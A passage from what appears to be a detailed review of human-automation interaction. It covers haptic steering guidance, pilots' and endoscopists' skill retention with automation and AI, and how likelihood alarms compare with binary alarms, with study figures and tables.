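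| Guidance | Average distance from lane centre | The same if nobody held the wheel | Largest distance in a curve with guidance on | Largest distance in a similar curve after it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 m | – | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Outside a band | 0.21 m | 0.49 m | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Band with return to centre | 0.19 m | 0.33 m | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.16 m | 0.29 m | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
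| Strong continuous | 0.14 m | 0.16 m | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

Drivers with strong guidance steered most accurately while it worked and least accurately after it stopped, a trade-off similar to the one found with higher degrees of automation. Drivers with normal continuous guidance also strayed further on average after it stopped than drivers who had had no help, but the difference on this measure was not statistically significant. The band systems caused no detectable after-effect. The after-effects faded quickly as drivers adjusted.

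Petermeijer and others thought the after-effects less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance. In the curve after strong guidance stopped, drivers' minimum time to crossing the lane edge averaged 3.7 seconds, compared with about 2.4 seconds in normal unaided driving. But the 2.4-second figure is the minimum over about six and a half minutes and the 3.7-second figure is the minimum over 14 seconds, and a longer drive gives more chances for a low value. Over the same 14 seconds of road, unaided drivers had a minimum of 5.2 seconds.

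An after-effect is also poor evidence of inattention, because drivers who have been steering actively can show one. Drivers who had been resisting the continuous guidance tended to veer towards the inside of the curve when it stopped, presumably because they were still pushing against it.

Continuous guidance had one clear advantage: most drivers noticed when it stopped. The simple band system best preserved manual steering, but most drivers did not notice when it stopped. They could not have noticed, because they had been outside the band only 2.8% of the time and would have found out only when they next drifted and nothing pushed them back.

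### Driving faster with help

Petermeijer's simulator controlled the speed, whereas Melman and colleagues let 24 drivers choose their own. The drivers had to keep a car 1.8 metres wide between rows of cones 2.2 metres apart. They averaged 106 km/h without guidance and 113 km/h with continuous guidance, and the share of time they spent above 125 km/h rose from 10% to 24%. At the higher average speed, a car has about 15% more kinetic energy in a crash.

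The guidance still improved lane keeping. With it, drivers strayed beyond the cones 3.4% of the time instead of 7.2%, and they usually had more time before they would cross the edge of the lane, even at the higher speed. They had traded part of the safety gain for speed. That may be reasonable if the only danger is leaving the lane, but the guidance doesn't shorten the stopping distance when a child runs into the road. The cones, and a red dot that appeared whenever the car hit one, probably made the benefit of guidance unusually obvious and encouraged drivers to go faster. An earlier experiment by Mars and others found no increase in speed, though it compared separate groups and may have missed a modest effect.

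Melman and colleagues tested two remedies: a band system, which gave no guidance 84% of the time, and continuous guidance that faded out between 125 and 130 km/h. Drivers did not go significantly faster with either system than with no guidance, and both systems kept most of the improvement in lane keeping. Fourteen of the 24 drivers never went fast enough for the second system to start fading. But all of them had felt the guidance disappear during practice, and knowing they would lose it was apparently enough to keep them from driving faster. This second remedy is easy to implement, and it might work for other kinds of assistance that people are tempted to exploit.

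### When the driver is wrong

Drivers can override haptic guidance even when they are mistaken. In Itoh and Inagaki's blind-spot experiment, the most effective system controlled the angle of the tyres to cancel the driver's steering. Stiffening the steering wheel prevented about as many collisions as an alert did, and drivers accepted the cancelling system as readily as the stiffer wheel. Itoh and Inagaki concluded that a person does not always need to have final authority.

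Abbink and colleagues define haptic shared control as control in which the position of the wheel still directly controls the vehicle. By that definition, the most effective system in the experiment did not share control. A force that the driver can overcome may fail in a blind-spot emergency, because a driver who has not seen the other car may push harder against it.

But cancelling the driver's steering is safe only if the machine's judgement is sound. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent human-error accidents?"), gives the example of a full petrol tanker that brakes suddenly just ahead. If braking alone cannot prevent a collision, the driver may have to change lanes even though another car is approaching from behind. A system that considers only the approaching car would block that lane change.

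### Cooperative steering on the road

Many production cars have lane centring, which steers continuously while the driver supervises. These systems respond differently when the driver turns the wheel slightly. In cooperative steering, lane centring stays on while the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane. According to Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving*, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist works this way, whereas Tesla's Autopilot switches lane centring off and General Motors' Super Cruise suspends it until the driver stops steering. Losing the assistance after every small correction gives drivers a reason to stop making them.

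The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan cars with partial driving automation. At the time, only the Ford and Nissan systems were cooperative. Owners watched a video of a driver steering from one side of the lane to the other and said what they thought their own system would do, according to the Cars.com article *Study: Partial Driving Automation May Be Teaching Drivers Wrong Behaviors*. Most owners in every group believed that their system would keep helping.

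IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of cooperative systems were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would drive hands-free in situations that would worry most people. The difference is large, but it is based on what owners said they would do. Owners also chose their own cars, and Tesla buyers may differ from Nissan buyers in ways that affect how they drive.

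Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, which could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. In an earlier IIHS survey, users of both Super Cruise and Autopilot were more likely than ProPILOT users to do things that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, even though Autopilot, like the version of ProPILOT in the survey, requires hands on the wheel. Advertising and brand reputation could also contribute. To isolate the effect of cooperative steering, researchers could give drivers identical cars and change only how the software responds to their steering.

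IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist, a lane-centring system, as they were at the start. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports that IIHS has seen more distraction and no safety benefit from combining lane centring with adaptive cruise control.

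### Hands on the wheel, mind elsewhere

Shared control seems to keep drivers informed about the steering. They feel what the motor is doing, and when guidance is continuous, they usually notice if it stops. The evidence that they also pay attention to the traffic is weak.

Abbink and colleagues attribute the faster responses in their emergency experiment to muscles and reflexes reacting to the force on the wheel before the driver has had time to think. This is useful in an emergency, but it also means that a driver's hands can follow the wheel without much thought. A sensor that checks for hands on the wheel could not distinguish this from attentive steering.

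In Petermeijer's experiment, some drivers resisted the strong guidance while others almost let go of the wheel. With nobody holding the wheel, strong guidance would have kept the car closer to the centre of the lane than the average unaided driver did. Even the simplest band system would have kept an unattended car within half a metre of the centre on average, on that smooth and empty road. Drivers who stopped paying attention would therefore have had little warning from the car's path.

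Drivers noticed red squares on the screen about 0.03 seconds faster with continuous guidance than with the simple band system, which suggests that they had a little attention to spare. In the simulator, the experimenters had asked them to look for the squares, but on a real road they might give that attention to a phone.

Halin and colleagues propose a simple way to judge whether a driver and car can handle the driving together. They score the available capacity of each from 0 to 1 and, assuming perfect cooperation, treat the pair as barely adequate when the scores add up to 1. A driver at 0.3 and a car at 0.8 would pass. But the car's help may have lowered the driver's capacity to 0.3, a danger Halin and colleagues acknowledge, and if the guidance fails, the pair is left with only the driver's 0.3. They also regard the best way to combine shared and traded control as an open question.

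None of the steering experiments lasted long enough for boredom to become a serious problem. Petermeijer's participants spent about seven minutes with each system and Melman's about 13, including practice. Neither experiment made the guidance steer towards the wrong place, such as a closed lane, which would have tested whether drivers were watching the road or only following the wheel.

Until someone runs that test over longer drives, it is safest to assume that physical contact helps attention only if the driver still has to contribute to the steering. Weaker guidance is more likely to require this, because the car wanders when the driver stops steering. But a driver who has fallen asleep is better off with stronger guidance.

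## Periodic manual operation and the retention of skill

Shared steering keeps the driver involved all the time. Bainbridge suggested another remedy, in which the automation does the whole job most of the time and the person periodically does it by hand. Ten minutes of manual work may improve monitoring for the next half hour or so, although a later attempt to replicate this failed. Skills fade over months or years, so the case for regular practice depends on which skills fade and how quickly.

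### Which skills fade first

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) write in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that the pilots kept their hand-eye skills if they had learned them well at the start, but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. The hand-eye skills are scanning the dials and moving the controls. The cognitive skills include remembering procedures, keeping track of which steps remain, picturing where the aircraft is and recognising that something is wrong.

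American rules require more recent practice for flying solely by instruments, which demands more thought, than for flying by sight. A pilot who has not flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but after six months without flying, a pilot may no longer fly solely by instruments.

Some cognitive skills fade more slowly. Casner and colleagues cite a 2011 paper from the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* as evidence of rapid forgetting, but its title reports that complex procedural skills last at least a year after one session of realistic simulation. How fast people forget probably depends on the procedure and how they learned it.

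Unlike pilots who have stopped flying, pilots who use automation may still practice their skills. Many airlines let them switch the automation off now and then, and they are supposed to check its work. For example, when the flight computer calculates where to begin the descent, the crew should make a rough calculation of their own. If pilots do make these checks, supervision itself might maintain their cognitive skills.

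### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues tested this with sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. In a NASA simulator, the pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. They flew by hand, both with a flight director showing them which control movements to make and with only the basic instruments, which pilots call flying on raw data. All sixteen had practised raw-data flying in their original training, but only two still did it even occasionally.

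Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' handling skills were rusty but largely intact. During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 8% of the time on autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% by hand on raw data. These differences were not statistically significant, though sixteen pilots are too few to rule out a real one. Pilots had more trouble with the missed approach, where they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other.

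The pilots then had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight computer or its map. None of them had practised this recently.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
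| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. The pilots remembered how to operate the equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong. But when one altimeter lagged, five of the sixteen did not check the others, and all five strayed from their altitude. In the last failure, every airspeed reading became unreliable, much as on Air France Flight 447. Fifteen pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, half of them at least four times. At the first warning, fourteen lowered the nose but only five added thrust.

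The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers with less automation, and nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier. It therefore shows what these pilots could not do, but not how much of the problem automation caused. Some of the gap between their manual and mental skills may also come from differences in practice rather than the kind of skill, since eleven of the sixteen sometimes flew with the autopilot off but none practised navigating by beacons.

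The pilots' reports of their thoughts provide some evidence that supervision can preserve skill if the supervisor follows the flight. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following the automation in their daily work and lost the skills as a result. But an easily distracted pilot would probably make more errors regardless of past habits with automation, and a correlation among sixteen people cannot separate the two explanations.

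### How much practice, and how hard

Other studies suggest that handling also depends on recent practice. Ebbatson and others reported in 2010 that airline pilots' manual handling was related to their recent flying experience. In 2016 Haslbeck and Hoermann found that recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how precisely pilots flew by hand. These findings are compatible with Casner's results, because a precise measure can detect a small decline in skill long before a pilot strays 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Neither study assigned pilots to different amounts of practice, so they don't show how much practice is enough.

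In 2013 the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when workload is low. The alert is advisory and doesn't specify a number of hours. NuScale similarly plans to have its reactor operators do some normally automated tasks by hand.

Pilots on long flights have few opportunities to fly by hand. The pilots in Casner's sample had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. If, for illustration, each flight lasted ten hours and two pilots took turns to land, each pilot would make about 31 landings a year. Ten minutes of hand-flying per landing would total about five hours, less than 1% of the year's flying. Long flights also often carry extra pilots who need landings, which leaves fewer for each pilot.

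A single practice interval is also unlikely to suit every skill. Suppose that, without practice, handling declines by 1% a month and diagnosis by 10%. To keep both above 90% of their original level, an operator would need to refresh handling about every ten months and diagnosis every month, so a schedule based on handling could let diagnosis lapse. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured how fast skills decline in most supervisory jobs.

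What pilots practise may matter more than how long they practise. Casner and colleagues think that following a flight director's commands probably does little to keep instrument scanning sharp, because the pilot no longer has to work out the control movements from the dials. They recommend more practice on raw data and much more on navigation and diagnosis, possibly on inexpensive computer simulators. Seven of the sixteen pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, yet they handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. This may be because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn to handle those but not how to investigate a strange one.

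A related weakness of the federal advice is that pilots practise when workload is low, which is the safest time on a real flight, but usually have to take over in bad weather, with alarms sounding and instruments giving conflicting readings. Simulators can safely reproduce those conditions, although pilots tend to expect trouble in a simulator. It makes sense to maintain handling skills on real flights and practise diagnosis in simulators.

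### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most discussed recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A detection system marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

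Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off automatically by date, so doctors who used it on some days worked without it on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after.

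The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) that remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and the doctors found about as many cancers as before. If they were missing more growths, the extra ones they missed were probably less dangerous.

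The trial assigned AI and non-AI days at random, but it did not randomise the comparison relevant here, between an earlier period and a later one. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that heavier workloads and fatigue could explain the fall. He also doubts that doctors with more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

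Other details point away from simple forgetting. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start fell furthest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations even with AI, less than they had found without it in the earlier period. In previous trials, detection rates had been about eight percentage points higher with AI. Either the doctors had become much less careful on all days, or something else about the later period made adenomas harder to find or less common.

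The doctors had also kept practising without AI, since 47% of the examinations in the study were still unassisted after the system arrived. This is far more manual work than any airline or power station would schedule, so if AI did cause the fall, disuse is an unlikely mechanism. A change in how doctors search is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when a detection system was running, and another in which readers of mammograms found less when they expected AI support. Doctors who learn to wait for a marker may keep waiting for one when the system is off.

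In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors might spend less effort scanning every frame and more exposing hidden parts of the bowel and judging which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when AI is missing or misleading. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits seem the more useful proposal, because the Polish doctors worked without AI nearly half the time and their detection rate still fell. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

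### Later studies

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and others found no such decline. The study followed endoscopists through more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at a single centre, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved even in examinations without AI, and those who started with low rates stayed the same. The team included developers of the detection system, and doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. The editorial wrongly attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced endoscopists, since everyone in that study was highly experienced.

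*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen Norwegian doctors performed before AI, with AI and after its removal. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
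| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was in use. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting level. The less experienced group's apparent gain almost vanished when the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. Three of its seven doctors, all with below-average detection rates from the start, performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate.

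This is reassuring, but it does not contradict the Polish result as directly as it seems to. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones that Polish doctors missed. And AI had not improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may have largely ignored it and never come to rely on it.

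The timing of AI use also differed, with Polish doctors alternating between days with and without AI, while Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear after AI is removed. If so, the doctors most at risk are those who switch back and forth, as they would in a programme of occasional unaided practice. A crossover trial could test this by having the same doctors alternate days with and without AI in one period and work in long blocks of each in another.

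Reviewers have not settled whether clinical AI erodes skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from October 2026, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on skill retention after exposure to clinical AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy*, published a month earlier, called the evidence inconsistent because it also considered a prospective trial that found neither deskilling nor upskilling.

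### Skills that people never acquire

Beginners who start with AI may never gain the skills that experienced pilots and doctors risk losing. Bainbridge feared the same for the successors of the first supervisors. Casner and colleagues warn that their fairly reassuring result on aircraft handling assumes thorough initial training and may not hold if airlines cut that training.

Trifonov and Levit (2026), in *The generative paradox*, describe an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. On average, those assigned AI assistance later understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Developers who engaged more actively with the AI tended to learn more, but this analysis was exploratory, and more motivated people may have chosen to use it that way. Reading and debugging are also the skills programmers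 need to supervise AI-written code.

The effect of AI help on learning seems to depend on its form. In a field experiment by Bastani and others, students with unrestricted access to AI did better at mathematics while they had it, but worse without it soon afterwards. A version that was designed with teachers' input and gave limited help largely avoided this loss. In another study, a carefully designed AI tutor produced substantial gains in undergraduate physics. AI assistance can therefore prevent learning when it does the part of the work that the student was meant to learn from, but it doesn't do so in general.

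Trifonov and Levit separate three outcomes that are often grouped together as "deskilling". People may perform better with help but learn nothing, learn less than they would have without help, or lose an ability they once had. The programming study compared people with and without AI, so it is evidence of the second outcome. Showing the third requires testing the same people before and after, as in the Polish and Norwegian studies.

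### Counting retained skill as an outcome

Designers usually divide work according to how well person and machine will perform together. Trifonov and Levit propose "developmental function allocation", in which designers also consider how the division will affect what people can do later. They would ask which act a person needs to remain able to perform, who supplies the reasoning for it now, and what the person can do without equivalent help.

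Which tasks people should keep doing themselves depends on the person and the job. An engineer may lose nothing important by delegating transcription or routine calculation, but delegating fault diagnosis removes the experience that makes a good diagnostician. A designer would choose the task to protect in advance, by analysing the job and how novices go wrong. The organisation would later test people without help, with separate measures of understanding, justification, error detection, recovery from failures and adaptation to new cases. A person might do well on one and badly on another, as Casner's pilots did when they noticed a faulty instrument but failed to work out which one to trust.

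Trifonov and Levit suggest reversing the usual order of work with AI assistants, so that the person first proposes a strategy or a diagnosis and the AI then questions it and helps where necessary. Pilots who estimate the start of their descent before looking at the computer's answer already do something similar. This gives them practice on every flight and a figure to check the computer's answer against.

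The proposal addresses the objection to Fitts's list that dividing the work changes people's abilities, but it is a position paper aimed mainly at education and reports no experiment. It also leaves the designer with the hard decision of how much performance to give up today for an ability that someone may need in five years. A school can accept slower work because learning is its purpose, but in a hospital or an airline the lower performance would harm patients or passengers.

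### The cost of practice and its value to a supervisor

The colonoscopy figures allow a rough estimate of how many detections would be lost to practice. Suppose a clinic performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switches its AI off for 200 of them so that doctors can practise. In the Polish study's later period, detection was 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without it, and in the earlier trials it was 8.1 points higher. At those rates, doctors would find adenomas in about 6 to 16 fewer patients each year.

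If the AI breaks down for 1% of examinations, and practice restores all six percentage points of detection that the Polish doctors lost, the clinic would make a detection in less than one additional patient a year. Preparing for breakdowns cannot justify this much practice. The practice would make up for the detections missed while working without the AI only if it also raised detection in the 800 assisted examinations by somewhere between 0.7 and 2 percentage points. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid most of those missed detections, but doctors cannot learn to handle the instrument from a recording.

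Much depends on whether doing a task by hand makes someone better at supervising it, and the evidence is thin. In Casner's experiment, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight about 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% when flying on raw data. Manual flying held their attention, but nobody measured whether they followed the automation more closely after switching it back on. In the Berlin life-support experiment, students who carried out repairs themselves stayed good at repairs but accepted as many wrong diagnoses as the others.

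The argument for practising judgement is stronger. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, gradually lose the critical skills that oversight requires. They cite developers who relied on an agent's plan to tell them what it would do, and who assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Typing more code by hand would probably not correct either habit. Developers would need to practise finding out why plausible code is wrong, just as Casner's pilots needed to practise comparing instruments.

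Mitchell and colleagues want organisations that deploy agents to rotate overseers and preserve their knowledge of the underlying work. Their paper is also a position paper, and it does not specify how much manual work an overseer needs. To test this directly, researchers could give one group of supervisors regular practice at the task, a second group the same hours of diagnosing faults in the automation's work, and a third no extra practice. After several months, they would introduce a fault none of the supervisors had seen before and measure who noticed it, who understood it and who could take over.

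## Alarms that state how likely the danger is

Practice can prepare supervisors to deal with a fault, but someone or something still has to notice it, and Bainbridge left that job to automatic alarms. Most alarms are binary, meaning they either sound or stay silent. Designers usually set them to sound at weak signs of danger, since a missed danger could kill someone and a false alarm seems only to waste time. But operators who hear many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding.

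A likelihood alarm has more than two states, each showing how probable the danger is. A panel in a chemical plant might show green for normal, amber for "possibly too hot" and red for "too hot". Operators can respond to red at once and check amber alerts when their other work allows. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), distinguish likelihood alarms from alarms that show how urgent a danger is or how much time remains. Amber on a likelihood alarm means the system is less sure of the danger, and doesn't indicate how long the operator has to act.

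### Hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers analyse alarms with signal detection theory, which starts from the fact that safe and dangerous situations can produce the same reading. A vessel at 90°C may be overheating, or it may be a healthy vessel on a hot day. The alarm sounds when the reading passes a threshold, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
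| Danger | Hit | Miss |
| No danger | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of dangers that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe situations that do. A lower threshold raises both rates and a higher one lowers both. To get more hits without more false alarms, engineers need a sensor or an analysis that separates danger from safety better. The theory measures this separation, or sensitivity, as

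*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10% give a *d*′ of 1.64 − (−1.28), or about 2.9.

An operator who hears an alarm wants to know the chance that the danger is real, which is called the alarm's positive predictive value. As with the classifiers that detect disengaged supervisors, this value depends on the base rate, here the share of all situations that are dangerous. Suppose an alarm with the rates above checks 100,000 situations, of which 1% are dangerous. It sounds for 950 of the 1,000 dangerous situations and for 9,900 (10%) of the 99,000 safe ones. Only 950 of the 10,850 alarms, about 9%, are therefore true.

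Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when threats are rare, so improving detectors helps less than one might expect. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport scanner that correctly classifies 95% of threats and 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of the scanner's alarms are true. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%. People easily confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat, which is 95% here, with the chance of a threat given an alarm.

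Now add a second, higher threshold to the alarm in the first example. Suppose that 60% of dangers pass it, along with 0.5% of safe situations. These rates imply almost the same sensitivity, so the detector itself is no better. The 100,000 situations then divide as follows:

| State | Dangerous | Safe | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 600 | 495 | 55% |
| Amber | 350 | 9,405 | 4% |
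| Green | 50 | 89,100 | 0.06% |

The operator now has better information, because a red light is worth an immediate response. But amber is wrong 96% of the time, and the operator may ignore it. An operator who answered every red light and no amber ones would miss 400 of the 1,000 dangers, including 350 that triggered an amber light. To catch the other 600 with the binary alarm, the operator would have to respond to about 63% of its alarms, or nearly 6,900, instead of 1,095 red lights.

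Ignoring an amber light is sometimes reasonable. Responding to every amber light would mean about 27 unnecessary responses for each danger caught. That is worthwhile if a response takes ten seconds and the danger is an explosion, but probably not if each response shuts down the plant.

### Why people stop responding

After repeated false alarms, people respond less to new ones. This is called the cry-wolf effect, and the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about it in the 1980s. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) cites experiments in which people responded more slowly to alarms, or ignored them completely, when fewer than half were true.

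In 2001 Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means trusting its silence and doing other work. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance. A low threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses, so it tends to make operators trust alarms less and silence more. This can lead them to ignore alarms and also to stop looking for danger when no alarm sounds. Complete reliance on silence is a form of complacency, and Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, notes that it does the most harm the first time the alarm misses a danger.

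People often answer alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms are true, a habit called probability matching. If 70% of alarms are true, they answer about 70% of them. This is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell which alarms are true. If ignoring a true alarm and answering a false one are equally bad, a person who answered every alarm would be right 70% of the time, but a person who matched would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

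When alarms are very reliable or very unreliable, people stop matching their response rate to the share of alarms that are true and instead answer nearly all of them or nearly none. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek ran four experiments on unreliable alarms. In the first, 8% of participants answered nearly every alarm when half the alarms were true, and 90% did when nine in ten were true (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020, *Do We Really Need More Stages?*). When fewer than 40% of the alarms were true, many more participants ignored nearly all of them.

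Research has not clearly confirmed that a loss of trust causes the cry-wolf effect, though that seems the natural explanation. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey varied how reliable an alarm was and kept its other properties constant. Participants' perceptions of the alarm predicted how often they responded. If people decide whether to respond mainly based on how often they think an alarm is right, telling them to take an unreliable alarm seriously will probably do little.

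### Early results

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms in 1988 and tested one. As Colcombe describes the experiment, participants did an easy or hard tracking task while making decisions about a second display with the help of an alarm. The alarm was either binary or had four states: silence, "possible signal", "likely signal" and "urgent signal". The extra states did not affect tracking, and they improved decisions only when tracking was hard. However, the experiment had only four participants.

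Wickens and Colcombe's 2007 paper, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, reported less encouraging results from two experiments, each with twelve student pilots. The pilots did a tracking task, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a small traffic display. A new aircraft appeared on the display every ten seconds, and the pilots had to pick out those that would pass within three miles. A binary alert turned the display's border red or played the spoken words "conflict conflict". The three-level version added an amber border, or the words "traffic traffic", for aircraft that were hard to judge because they would pass at three or four miles.

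The three-level alert had no general benefit and sometimes made performance worse. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with it. It sped up pilots' responses to conflicts when tracking was easy but slowed them when tracking was hard. In the second experiment, pilots also detected conflicts less accurately with it when tracking was hard. That is the opposite of the 1988 result. A busy pilot may have no attention to spare for interpreting an amber alert.

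The second experiment also had a lower threshold, with four false alarms for every miss instead of equal numbers. Pilots detected conflicts much more accurately than in the first experiment and tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe take this as support for low thresholds, though they could not fully explain the size of the improvement, and the two experiments used different pilots. But Colcombe's dissertation, which appears to cover the same tracking experiments, reports more tracking error when there were more false alarms. About 70% of the alerts in the second experiment were still true, because roughly half of all the aircraft were on a conflicting course. The experiment therefore hardly tested the cry-wolf effect, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying the result to much rarer dangers.

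### Sorting containers in Berlin

The clearest evidence for likelihood alarms comes from an experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey at the Technical University of Berlin, in which 60 people ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals by subtracting one number from another and typing in the answer. Every eight seconds, a container of the finished product also went through an automatic quality check, and participants decided whether to click "repair". About 30% of the containers were faulty.

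Half the participants had a binary alarm, which gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, 43% of them true. The other half had a three-state alarm that gave the same 68 alerts but split them into 16 red alarms, 88% of them true, and 52 amber warnings, 29% of them true. Within each half, some participants could also click "check" to see a container's raw data, which showed for certain whether it was faulty.

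Among participants who could not check the raw data, those with the binary alarm responded to 67% of alerts. Those with the three-state alarm responded to 99% of red alarms and 31% of amber warnings, and the amber rate almost exactly matched the probability that an amber warning was correct. They also made significantly fewer wrong decisions. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that both unnecessary repairs and missed faults fell, but judging by the response rates, only unnecessary repairs did. Participants could not tell a true alert from a false one of the same colour, so they should have responded equally often to both. On that assumption, unnecessary repairs dropped from about 26 to about 14 per 100 containers, while both groups missed about 11 of the 30 faulty ones.

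When people could check alerts before acting, the extra state became useful for deciding which ones to check. People with the binary alarm checked 92% of alerts. People with the three-state alarm also checked 92% of amber warnings, but they acted on 63% of red alarms without checking. The two groups made equally few errors. The three-state group completed more chemical orders, with or without the option to check, presumably because its members spent less time on alerts. This is the best result for likelihood alarms in the series, though the check was quick and removed all doubt, which is rare with real instruments.

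The contrast with the pilots' results has a simple possible explanation. Wiczorek and Manzey object that the cockpit alert showed distance rather than likelihood. But the counts of alerts in the two studies also show that the extra state did much more for the red alarm in Berlin. The percentages here are the shares of alerts that were true:

| Experiment | Binary alarm | Top state | Middle state |
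|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and Colcombe, first experiment | 78% | 81% | 48% |
| Wickens and Colcombe, second experiment | 72% | 71% | 50% |
| Wiczorek and Manzey | 43% | 88% | 29% |

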